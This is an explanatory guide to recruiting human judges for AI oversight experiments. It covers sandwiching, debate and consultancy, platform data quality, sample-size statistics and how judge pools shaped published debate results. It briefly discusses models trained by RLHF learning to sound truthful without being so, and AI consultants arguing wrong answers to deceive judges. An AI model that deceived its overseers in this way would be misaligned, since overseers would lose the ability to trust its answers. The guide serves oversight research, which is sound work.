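# Recruiting and screening human participants for AI oversight experiments

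## What the people in an oversight experiment are asked to do

In an oversight experiment, people judge answers or arguments from a source that knows more than they do, usually an AI system but sometimes a human expert standing in for one. These experiments are part of research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents this definition alongside one from 2016, which is about making good use of a limited amount of human supervision.

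The worry behind the research comes from how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards whatever they rate highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell a true answer from one that only sounds true, training will produce models that sound truthful but may not be.

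Whether a given method fixes this depends partly on human psychology, so researchers test it on people. Irving and Askell (2019) argued for such experiments in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They suspected that seeing two opposing arguments would improve a judge's reasoning if the judge was above some threshold of ability, and would worsen a weaker judge's biases. They called this only an intuition. If it is roughly right, two teams could run the same protocol with judges from opposite sides of the threshold and reach opposite conclusions.

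### One question in three designs

Bowman and colleagues drew some of their questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. In one, a landowner sells part of his farm to a development company, and the deed says that later owners may subdivide the land only into lots of at least two acres, for single-family houses. The task is to classify this provision as an easement (a right to use someone else's land), an affirmative covenant (a promise to do something), a covenant for quiet enjoyment (a promise not to disturb an occupant) or a negative covenant (a promise not to do something). The correct answer is the negative covenant, which a property lawyer should recognise at once but most other people would have to guess.

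In a sandwiching experiment, the model knows more about the task than the non-experts taking part but less than the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model without help from the experts, who only check the result at the end. This puts the non-experts in roughly the position everyone would be in with a much stronger model, except that the experts can still catch their mistakes.

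One participant in Bowman and colleagues' study began the deed question by describing the sale without listing the answer options. The model's answer was "restrictive covenant", which was not one of the options, and asking for synonyms did not help. The participant then cleared the conversation, asked what three of the four options meant, asked which of them fitted a limit on lot size, and checked the meaning of the fourth. After clearing the conversation again, the participant asked the whole question from scratch, got the same answer as before, and chose it. Participants cannot verify the law, so their job is to look for inconsistency in the model's answers. The study simplified sandwiching by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using an answer key in place of the experts.

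In debate, two AI systems or people argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Suppose one debater defends "affirmative covenant" and the other "negative covenant". The first might say that the deed obliges the buyer to build family houses, which is a duty to act. The second can reply that the deed doesn't oblige anyone to build and only limits what they may build. A judge with no legal training can follow that exchange. Researchers hope this holds generally, so that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

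In consultancy, a single adviser with no opponent tries to convince the judge, who may ask questions. In the usual version, the experimenters make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. On the deed question, the judge might hear only the case for "affirmative covenant" and would have to find the flaw in it alone. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where one person relies on one unreliable source. The even split keeps the comparison with debate fair, since the judge in both designs starts with two equally likely answers. But it may make consultancy too easy for debate to beat, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They also ran "open consultancy", in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend.

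Recruitment depends largely on why the judges don't know the answer. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the debaters had read a science fiction story and the judges had not. Almost any careful reader can fill that role, and in 91% of the debates the judges' opening probabilities lay between 45% and 55%. With the deed question, no text is hidden, and the difficulty depends on what the participant already knows. The experimenters therefore have to find people who lack the relevant knowledge, and a former estate agent would be a problem because they may already know the answer.

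### Scoring the judge

Judge accuracy is the share of judgments that match the experimenters' answer key. Guessing gives 50% with two options and 25% with four. The highest achievable accuracy is usually somewhat below 100%, because answer keys contain mistakes. Michael and colleagues had their debaters rate the key after each session, and estimated from the ratings that a perfect judge would score about 92.5%.

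Participants can score well without judging the answers themselves. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants worked with a model that was right on 75% of the questions, so someone who always accepted its answer would score 75%. In consultancy, if the consultant is right half the time, always accepting its answer would score 50%. A score of 75% therefore means little unless the reader knows how often the adviser was right.

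Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) avoided this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* by reporting macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the judge is right when giving that verdict) and recall (how many of the cases deserving that verdict the judge catches). Suppose a judge accepts all of 100 answers, 75 of which are correct. For "correct", precision is 0.75 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.86. For "incorrect", F1 is zero because the judge never gives that verdict. Macro-F1 is therefore 0.43, even though 75% of the judge's verdicts are right.

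Some studies ask judges for a probability as well as a choice. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue the session. Someone who continues twice and ends at 90% on the right answer scores about −0.25. Someone who ends at 10% on the right answer scores about −3.4, and an immediate fifty-fifty guess scores −1. Judges do best on average by reporting what they believe and stopping when another round is unlikely to tell them much. A participant who does not understand the rule will respond to it badly, so this kind of scoring asks more of recruits than a simple choice does.

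### The usual comparisons

A judge's accuracy with help has to be compared with a baseline. Bowman and colleagues compared the following on their two tasks, the exam questions and a set of questions about a long story with a five-minute limit.

| Who answers | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
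| Participant with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Expert (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants scored 18 points higher on the exam questions with the model's help. They also scored 10 points above the model at its best, which is the more demanding comparison because they could have matched the model simply by accepting its answers. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the effect of a method in sandwiching as the gap that remains between non-expert and expert supervision. With the model's help, participants closed 18.2 of the 32.8 points between themselves and the experts, or about 55%.

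The 90% for experts on the exam questions is the benchmark authors' guess at what a committee of experts would score, because nobody had measured it. On the reading task, the "experts" were readers without a time limit. The participant rows rest on four people per task. Bowman and colleagues had hired five for each, but dropped one from each group for doing far better unaided than the others, since a sandwiching experiment needs non-experts who know less than the model. The result therefore applies to people who lack the knowledge, not to everyone the team hired.

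### Whom the participant stands in for

The participants matter to the researchers mainly as stand-ins for a target population, the overseers the study is meant to support a conclusion about. This field has at least four possible target populations.

The human overseer of an AI system can be a paid rater whose judgments become training data, or a professional who has to accept or reject a model's work. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that much of the research treats oversight as a source of training signals, while the overseer of a system in use is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. For a high-stakes decision, a developer would presumably want the best expert available. The overseer can also be any human facing a more capable system. Bowman had something like this last case in mind in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*,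 where he set the goal of using language models to answer factual questions that no human could otherwise answer.

According to *Comprehension Audits*, there is no documented case of a frontier AI company using such protocols in production. The target population is to that extent hypothetical, so researchers have to say whom they mean. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) sets a good example, although it is about human baselines for AI tests and not about oversight. It proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Many studies say less. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems that people use together with AI, reviewed 13 language-technology papers with user evaluations. Three had recruited domain experts, and the others gave no details of their users' background or relied on crowd workers and students. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*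 (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, developers state how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and anything in the recruitment likely to have biased the sample.

Sandwiching provides an argument for using ordinary participants. The gap between lay people and today's models is like the one that will separate experts from later models, so a method that helps lay people now should help experts later. This assumes that only the size of the gap matters, which would be wrong if experts also judge differently from lay people in some other way, for instance by trusting their first impressions more. Irving and Askell listed as an open question whether the ability to judge carries over from one domain to another. They thought it might, even where knowledge does not, because weighing an argument is a different skill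 from knowing the facts.

### Comparable groups and typical participants

In random assignment, chance decides which condition each participant gets. Recchia and colleagues, for example, recruited 192 people through Prolific, an online marketplace for short paid tasks. They accepted only workers with an approval rate of at least 97% and a desktop or laptop computer, then randomly assigned each to one of four conditions. Only half of the participants read arguments for both possible answers before talking to the model.

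If a quarter of the 192 participants were unusually careful readers, random assignment would put about 24 of them in each half. The split would rarely be exact. With 96 people per half, the standard error of the difference in their shares is √(0.25 × 0.75 × 2/96), or about 6 percentage points. Random assignment also roughly balances every other trait, including ones nobody thought to measure, and significance tests allow for imbalances of this size. With ten people per group, the standard error would be about 19 points, so randomisation protects a small study much less.

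Without random assignment, the groups may differ in more than the protocol. Michael and colleagues collected data from February to August 2023 but added consultancy only in June, and the set of debaters changed over those months. They checked their analysis with partial controls, but some of the difference between debate and consultancy could in principle reflect who was taking part at the time.

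Random assignment determined which of the 192 participants read the arguments, but not who joined Prolific, kept a 97% approval rate and signed up that day. The participants are therefore not necessarily typical of any wider group. A representative sample would have to be drawn from the target population so that it mirrors that population, ideally by giving each member a known chance of selection.

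Suppose, for illustration, that debate on questions like the one about the deed raises accuracy by 20 points for people without legal training and by 2 points for people with it. The average gain in any group is the average of these two gains, weighted by each type's share of the group. In an online pool where 95% have no legal training, that is 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 2, or 19.1 points. Among reviewers at a property firm, where 10% have no legal training, it is 3.8 points. A perfectly randomised experiment in the pool would correctly find a gain of 19.1 points, but a reader who applied that result to the firm would overestimate the gain there by a factor of five.

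Researchers can sometimes correct for a sample that doesn't match the target population by reweighting the results. To do this, they must know which traits change the effect, and the gain for each type of person must be the same in the sample as in the population. They also need enough people of each type. A sample of 192 from the imaginary pool would include about ten people with legal training, too few to learn much about lawyers.

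A protocol's effects can differ between kinds of judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on both people and language models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Debate raised the people's accuracy and had mixed effects on the models'. People differ more from models than two groups of people differ from each other, so this result doesn't measure how much human pools differ. But it is evidence against assuming that a protocol has the same effect on every judge.

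### When the expert falls behind too

Sandwiching needs somebody who is better than the model, and such people are getting harder to find. Elasky and colleagues write that in domains where a program can check the answer, the best training methods now give performance rivalling the best humans, and only the hardest single-turn tests remain unsaturated. In medicine, Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that Microsoft's diagnostic system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. That was a controlled simulation, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026), and the doctors were generalists, so specialists in each disease might have done better. But in many clinics, generalists would be the ones using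 such a system.

According to *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), AI often outperforms unaided human overseers, but AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor.

Known answers are also scarcer for hard research problems. Existing protocols assume that one person can give a clear and correct judgment on each small piece of a task, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) predicts that experts will keep disagreeing about some pieces of these problems. Where experts disagree, experimenters have no answer key for scoring a judge. They therefore tend to use questions with checkable answers, which may not be the questions overseers will most need help with.

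An experiment on overseeing a diagnostic system like Microsoft's would now have to recruit physicians as its judges, a role that Bowman and colleagues gave to hired non-experts in 2022. It would also need confirmed diagnoses, not a second physician's opinion, to mark the judges right or wrong.

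## Choosing between crowd platforms, vetted contractors, students and experts

Experimenters can recruit judges from four sources. A crowd platform is an open online marketplace where many people take short paid tasks. A vetted contractor pool is a smaller group that a firm or research team has chosen for repeated, longer work. Universities can supply students, often in exchange for course credit. For work such as overseeing a diagnostic system, experimenters can recruit credentialed experts, who have a degree, licence or professional record in the field.

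### How each pool supplies people

On a crowd platform, participants choose studies from a list that shows the task, time and pay for each. Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) was the first such platform that researchers used widely. Prolific, where Recchia and colleagues recruited their 192 participants, works in much the same way with its own pool. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) put the number of active Prolific workers at about 102,000 in the United States, 53,500 in the United Kingdom and 12,800 in Canada.

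Experimenters never meet crowd workers. For each worker, the platform provides an identification number, answers to screening questions on topics such as age, first language and education, and a record of past work. Experimenters usually require an approval rate of at least 95% over at least 100 earlier tasks. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, accepted only Prolific workers with a perfect record.

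Approval rates are a limited filter because academic researchers customarily pay everyone who finishes, so a careless worker can keep a good record, as Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*. Sehgal and colleagues examined the records of 408 Prolific workers and found that researchers had approved 99.7% of submissions made without a chatbot's help and 99.6% of those made with it. Requiring a 95% approval rate therefore probably removes very few people. CloudResearch, a rival company, added stricter filters to MTurk by using a list of approved participants and blocking duplicate internet addresses and suspicious locations. It is now phasing out that service in favour of Connect, which has its own participant pool.

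Researchers can bring back the same crowd workers, at least on Prolific. A psychologist told Prolific in an interview that following people by their ID numbers was easy on its platform and very difficult on MTurk. Prolific's *Don't let participant recruitment slow your research down* mentions a 60-day study that kept 66% of its participants. The company presumably chose that example because it went well, so a team planning two months of work should expect to lose at least a third of its participants.

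Panel services such as Qualtrics and Lucid also recruit online, but they approach people who have already joined a panel. The service sets the pay and often limits a study to about 20 minutes. Several suppliers may bid to fill one study, so two studies bought from the same service can draw on different people. This makes panels awkward for oversight experiments, where teams often want to train judges or call them back.

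Contractors come through a firm that knows them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, needed people to judge debates between language models about stories the judges had not read. They recruited 30 through Pareto, a company that finds annotators by referral, and kept 21 after training and a test. Pareto's own account, *Advancing AI Alignment through Human-Judged LLM Debates*, explains how it kept them available: it guaranteed their hours over an extended period, gave them a week of feedback, and let researchers and workers talk directly. The researchers had tried other crowd-work firms first and found them slow to respond and reluctant to allow that contact. This is a sales page and the praise in it is worth little, but the arrangement it describes does fit the experiment, whose procedures changed from week to week. (Pareto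 calls these workers "experts", though the task required no credential.)

Working with contractors takes a lot of preparation. Khan and colleagues spent five weeks refining the procedure with their judges and another four running the test. They collected 6,476 judgments over more than a thousand paid hours, but only 953 came from the test phase.

Recruiting from student pools depends on the teaching calendar. Many departments use SONA, a system in which students sign up for studies to earn credit. In *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023) filled their paid samples in days but needed a 14-week semester to recruit the students. But the university knows who its students are, and they can come to a laboratory. Experimenters can presumably call the same students back until the term ends or the students have all the credit they need.

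Experts are the hardest to recruit in large numbers. Some are now available through crowd platforms. Prolific's *Train your models with verified domain expert participants, on demand* advertises filters such as "nurse" and "lawyer". Others come through employers, professional bodies or personal contacts, and somebody has to check their credentials. A licence is better evidence of what a person knows than anything in a crowd worker's record, but few practising physicians would be free for nine weeks of judging.

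### How the platforms compare

Companies with a commercial interest in the results have produced some of the evidence on platform quality. Researchers affiliated with Prolific, including its chief executive, published a comparison in which Prolific performed best. CloudResearch replied that the researchers had switched off many of its filters, and the Prolific team then republished with a second study that used them. Douglas and colleagues, who took no money from any platform, recruited 2,729 American adults from five sources for a survey of about eight minutes.

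The researchers counted respondents as high-quality only if they met all of these conditions. They had to take at least three minutes and pass at least four of five attention checks, which are items that someone who is reading will pass. Their worker ID, IP address and location had to be unique in the sample. Any comment they left at the end had to make sense, and they could not have ticked a box admitting that their answers were poor.

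| | MTurk | CloudResearch | Prolific | Qualtrics | SONA students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality respondents | 26.4% | 62.0% | 67.9% | 53.2% | 52.8% |
| Recognised the video they had watched | 52.2% | 81.8% | 83.5% | 75.0% | 73.0% |
| Correlation between two answers to the same question | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Cost per high-quality respondent | $4.36 | $2.00 | $1.90 | $8.17 | course credit |

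The top row makes every pool look worse than it probably was. At least 98% of the Prolific sample passed each attention check. Most of the losses were people who flagged their own answers as poor (14%), shared a location with another respondent (10%) or finished too fast (10%). The location rule would have excluded even attentive flatmates. Many students failed because they had abandoned the survey and restarted it, which left duplicate worker numbers. Justin Sulik, a psychologist interviewed for the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, expects 5% to 10% of online data to be junk, depending on the platform. Liu and colleagues' losses were in that range. They excluded 31 of 400 people (8%) for failing a question about the story or reading implausibly fast.

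The video row is more informative for an oversight experiment, because a judge also has to remember what somebody said a few minutes ago. Respondents watched one of three 75-second videos and later picked its description from three options, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. Assuming those who had forgotten the video guessed at random, about 75% of the Prolific sample and about 28% of the MTurk sample remembered it.

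People had chosen their own platforms, so the samples differed in other ways besides diligence. The Qualtrics respondents, for instance, were 64 years old on average. The results held when Douglas and colleagues controlled for demographic differences.

Judging a debate is harder than answering an eight-minute survey. In *From Lab-Testing to Web-Testing in Cognitive Research*, Uittenhove, Jeanneret and Vergauwe (2023) used a more demanding working-memory task that took 30 to 45 minutes. They tested 196 MTurk workers, 300 Prolific participants and 255 psychology students, 40 of whom did the task in a laboratory with an experimenter in the next room. Data quality was slightly lower for students tested online than for those in the laboratory. Prolific participants were almost indistinguishable from the students tested online, but MTurk workers differed so drastically that the team stopped recruiting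 them early, even though they had passed the usual filter of 95% approval and 100 tasks. Prolific participants did not have to pass that filter.

In the first of two studies in *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, MTurk workers did better than Prolific workers on attention checks. The second study, which began in February 2024 with 1,635 respondents on four platforms, added an "infrequency scale" of 11 items that attentive people almost always answer in the same way. On Prolific 97.3% of respondents passed it, compared with 5.1% on MTurk. Of all the MTurk respondents, 43% passed all three ordinary attention checks but failed the scale, probably because they had learned to recognise the ordinary checks. The study also measured the reliability coefficient of an established questionnaire, which approaches 1 when people answer related questions consistently.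 It was 0.07 on MTurk and 0.89 on Prolific.

More recent work also found problems with MTurk. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, compared online participants with people in a laboratory and with AI agents that complete studies by themselves, and found high-quality data on only some platforms. According to WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*, Prolific was comparable to the laboratory, while a large majority of the MTurk responses looked AI-assisted. Rankings like these go out of date quickly, so a team about to recruit should first check the Survey Data Quality Lab's *Data Quality Hub*, a public dashboard from the same project where researchers add pass rates from their own studies.

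Attentive samples tend to be less representative. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, with 13,053 respondents, found that samples built to demographic quotas resembled the population better but often gave less valid answers. Cohen and colleagues summarise the study as showing that Prolific and CloudResearch were strong on quality and weaker on representativeness, Lucid was the reverse, and MTurk was poor at both. Two attention checks early in a study improved validity without making the sample less representative.

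I would not choose MTurk on this evidence.

The ranking of the other pools is less certain because no participants in these studies judged an AI system's argument, and none were contractors or credentialed experts.

### Twenty-one judges or 369

Khan and colleagues' 21 contractors made 953 test judgments, about 45 each. Liu and colleagues had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective mystery. Having more than twice as many judgments does not make the first study more precise, because one unusually gullible contractor affects about 45 of them.

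The intraclass correlation, r, measures how much this matters. It is the share of the total variance in judgments that comes from differences between judges. If r is zero, knowing who made a judgment doesn't help predict whether it is right, and if r is one, each judge is always right or always wrong. If accuracy averages 80%, an r of 0.05 means that the judges' long-run accuracies have a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 9 percentage points.

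With N judgments in total and m per judge, the effective sample size is

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)r).

This is the number of judgments, each from a different person, that would give an equally precise average. For the contractors, m is 953/21, or 45.4. If r is 0.05, the denominator is 1 + 44.4 × 0.05 = 3.22, and the 953 judgments are equivalent to about 296 independent ones. For Liu and colleagues, m is 1, so the denominator is 1 and the number stays at 369. At 80% accuracy, the standard errors would be 2.3 points for the contractors and 2.1 for the crowd. Treating the 953 judgments as independent would understate the contractors' standard error as 1.3 points.

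The value of 0.05 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Assumed r | Effective size of 953 judgments by 21 judges |
|---|---|
| 0 | 953 |
| 0.01 | 660 |
| 0.05 | 296 |
| 0.10 | 175 |
| 0.20 | 96 |

The two designs break even at an r of about 0.036. Extra questions also bring diminishing returns, because the effective size can never exceed the number of judges divided by r. With 21 judges and an r of 0.05, that limit is 420.

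The formula leaves out the questions, which can matter more than the judges. Liu and colleagues' 68 debates all came from four stories, so each story received about 92 judgments. If one mystery is unusually hard, everyone who gets it tends to do badly. Khan and colleagues used 47 test questions, with about 20 judgments each. When judges and questions both vary, the denominator becomes

1 + (m − 1)r + (k − 1)q,

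where k is the number of judgments per question and q is the share of variance that comes from differences between questions (or stories, in Liu and colleagues' case). With r and q both at 0.05, the contractors' effective sample falls from 296 to about 228, and the crowd's falls from 369 to about 66. The study with 21 judges is now the more precise one.

Those figures apply to an estimate of average accuracy on questions of that kind in general. A comparison between conditions can be more precise. Liu and colleagues used every story in every condition, so a hard story did not favour one condition over another, but four stories are too few to show whether their manipulations would work equally well on others. Similarly, if each contractor judges both debates and consultancies, the judge's general ability largely cancels out of the difference between them. The penalty then depends on how much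 the benefit of debate varies from judge to judge.

A large effective sample also doesn't correct bias. Judges may improve with practice or get bored by the fortieth debate, and 369 newcomers may all misread the same instruction. Recruiting more people of the same kind would only make the biased estimate more precise.

### Making the choice in order

The choice of pool depends on five factors, and it helps to consider them in order. If a pool fails on either of the first two, the study can't answer its question, however little the pool costs.

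1. Start with the target population. For paid raters, vetted contractors are the closest match, because they do that kind of work. For physicians or property reviewers, the match is experts in that field. If the conclusion is about people in general, a crowd platform beats a student pool, whose members averaged 18.5 years old in Douglas and colleagues' sample. A panel with quotas may be closer still, at some cost in attention. Even a good platform can be off on particular traits: *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* raises this concern about opinions on AI.

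2. Next comes the knowledge gap. If the experimenters create it by hiding a text, all four pools remain open. If judges must lack some knowledge, as with the property deed, a crowd platform has the advantage, because it is large enough to turn away everyone who knows the answer and still fill the study. Psychology students would also serve for the deed, and law students would not. Where the AI system outperforms professionals, the experiment needs those professionals, since a lay person's failure would show nothing about them.

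3. The length of the work then narrows the field. For a single session of up to 45 minutes or so, crowd workers and students are both practical, as Uittenhove and colleagues' memory task showed. Panels are out beyond about 20 minutes. Work that needs training, feedback and several weeks of judging favours contractors, whose hours a firm can guarantee.

4. The number of independent judges pulls the other way. A study that needs hundreds of people points to a crowd platform, or to students if the team can wait a semester. With contractors or experts the team will have perhaps a few dozen, and should give each of them many different questions and have each work under every condition.

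5. Last is how far the team must know who is answering. This matters most when a judge could get the answer from a chatbot, as with the deed, or could return under a second account. Students in a laboratory are the safest choice, because an experimenter can check their identity and stay nearby. A contractor firm knows its workers, and experts have records to check. A crowd platform offers the least assurance, and quality varies widely: in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests for AI, depending on the platform.

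The later steps will often conflict. A team might want hundreds of judges for its main comparison and also want to know that each one is careful. For this, Celebi and colleagues recommend running a short baseline study with a broad online sample, then inviting only the people who gave good data to the main study. In effect, the team builds its own vetted pool from a crowd platform. This may work because bad behaviour seems to be concentrated in a few people. In Sehgal and colleagues' records, 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the submissions made with a chatbot's help. But the remaining judges are more careful than the crowd they came from, so the team has to return to the first step and check whether its target population is that careful too.

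## How the choice of judges changed results in debate and consultancy experiments

Differences within each published debate study are better evidence about judges than differences between studies, because from one study to the next the researchers also changed the debaters, the task and the comparison. In 2022, written arguments for both sides did not help crowd workers answer questions. In 2023, judges drawn mostly from a university debate team did well, and in 2024 trained contractors did slightly better. These results alone don't show that debate works only with good judges.

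### Readers working against the clock

These experiments all used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The texts were mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The researchers picked questions that people tend to get wrong when they only skim the story.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired freelance writers to argue for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations from the story. The judges were 194 MTurk workers, who had 90 seconds with the full story to choose between the two answers. They earned 15 cents per question and another 40 cents for each correct answer, which was meant to discourage guessing.

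The workers rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with the quotations, and the story with both the quotations and the arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the quotations. Adding the arguments did not improve their performance.

Careless workers are an unlikely explanation for the results, despite MTurk's poor record in later quality tests, because people clicking at random would not have done better with quotations. In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, those who said they read the quotations were also significantly more accurate than those who did not. Saying they read the arguments made no significant difference to accuracy. A quarter of the respondents mistrusted the arguments, but this was not associated with accuracy either.

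The arguments may have failed because they included no rebuttals. Later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They also changed the judges, hiring 32 people through the freelancing platform Upwork and keeping the 16 who did best in a pilot. These judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain.

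The judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. Abstentions lower all of these figures. When judges did pick an answer, they were right about 81% of the time without arguments and 78% with them. The researchers then made abstaining more attractive, and accuracy on the remaining answers was 82% to 83% with or without arguments. None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant.

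Arguments helped neither the open crowd nor a selected group of freelancers. This is some evidence that the failure was not due to using an open crowd, although there were only 16 judges and the time limit had also changed.

### Judges who were also debaters

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, all employed by New York University during the study. Twelve were undergraduates with at least a year of competitive debating experience, recruited from the university's debate team, which let the researchers advertise to its members. Six belonged to the research team, and the last was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. Everyone both debated and judged, so the judges knew from experience how dishonest debaters argue.

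These judges read only what the debaters wrote and the passages the debaters quoted, which the software marked as genuine. An average debate revealed 3.5% of the text. Judges could question the debaters and ask for as many rounds as they liked, though more rounds slightly lowered their score.

When people argued, the judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. When GPT-4 argued, they were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. Their accuracy was 10 points higher in debate than in consultancy when people argued, but 2 points lower when GPT-4 did, even though the judges came from the same pool. The 12-point difference between these gaps has a standard error of roughly 8 points, so it could be due to chance.

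GPT-4's weakness at deception may explain this swing. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judges 40% of the time. When GPT-4 defended the wrong answer, the judges chose correctly in 87% of consultancies, compared with 74% when it defended the right one. An opposing debater therefore had little deception to expose.

Individual judges did not contribute equally to each condition, so the researchers also fitted a model that gives each judge their own level of skill. Debate's lead over consultancy among human debaters remained significant, but only just (p = 0.0487, compared with 0.04 before). The model doesn't adjust for practice. The researchers added consultancy late in the study, so participants already had experience judging debates between people while they were still learning to question a consultant, which may explain some of the 10-point lead.

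### Trained contractors

Khan and colleagues chose their 21 contractors based on how much they agreed with each other and how good their explanations were. In the main test, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the judge saw the one that a model rated most persuasive.

The contractors were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, so debate again led by 10 points, this time with models arguing. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

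The researchers ran seven smaller experiments before the main test. Across all eight, accuracy in debates that judges only read, without taking part, ranged from 86% to 92%. Accuracy fell below that range in a later experiment with weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. The judges came from the same pool throughout, so something else must explain these differences, such as the debaters, the questions or the judges' growing experience.

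The mistakes also suggest a limit to what better judges could achieve. In 67% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had used evidence poorly, usually by choosing weak quotations. In 25%, the judge had missed or misread something. A debate could have more than one fault. In consultancy, by contrast, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 74% of the wrong verdicts. Judges who were better at questioning might have avoided some of those.

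Researchers at New York University later piloted debates about computer code. Their judges were five people who could not program and had already judged for Khan and colleagues. Keeping the same judges while changing the task is a good way to separate the effects of judge and task. But the pilots had too few judges, and their questions were too easy, to be conclusive.

GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are now far behind the best models, so the accuracy figures from 2023 and 2024, for every group of judges, are poor estimates of how well people would judge a debater built today.

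### Whether the judges explain the differences

| Study | Judges | Who argued | Access to the story | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 194 MTurk workers | Freelance writers | All of it, for 90 seconds | No gain from arguments |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | 16 selected freelancers | Freelance writers | All of it, for 5 minutes | 72% with both rounds, 75% with none |
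| Michael and colleagues | 19 students and researchers | The same people | Quotations only | Debate 84%, consultancy 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | The same pool | GPT-4 | Quotations only | Debate 78%, consultancy 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 selected contractors | GPT-4 Turbo | Quotations only | Debate 88%, consultancy 78% |

The last column mixes two comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared judging with arguments to judging without them, and their judges could consult the story and were already right about three times in four. The later studies compared debate to consultancy, in which the adviser was wrong half the time, and used judges who had no story to consult. An experimenter could use the same judges for both comparisons and find no gain on the first but a 10-point lead on the second.

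In Khan and colleagues' work, the nearest equivalent to the earlier comparison is between debate (88%) and no transcript at all (60%). Debate produced a gain of 28 points, but their judges had no other information, so they had much more room to improve.

Michael and colleagues offered three explanations for why their result differed from the earlier ones. Their debates could continue until the judge was satisfied, their judges could ask questions, and their judges could not skim the story. They did not include the quality of the judges as an explanation. Khan and colleagues then found that accuracy was identical whether or not judges could ask questions, and that debate still helped when it was fixed at three rounds. Hiding the story from judges therefore looks the most plausible of the three explanations.

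Practice and feedback also varied. The MTurk workers improved by about four points from their first ten questions to their last ten. The participants at New York University learned the right answer after every session and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. The contractors had their trial rounds but got no feedback during the main test. An experimenter could give any of these pools the same training, so an advantage from practice would not be a reason to prefer one source of judges over another.

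The questions also affect the results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used a language model as the judge, so the judge's ability did not change between questions.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Consultancy with a single adviser | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Debate's lead | 9.0 points | 9.0 points |

The judge's accuracy was 17 points lower on hard questions than on easy ones under both debate and consultancy, so debate's lead stayed the same. That drop is more than four times the difference in debate accuracy between the university debaters (84%) and the contractors (88%). Khan and colleagues also filtered their questions more strictly for clear answers, which could explain the four-point difference even if the two groups judged equally well.

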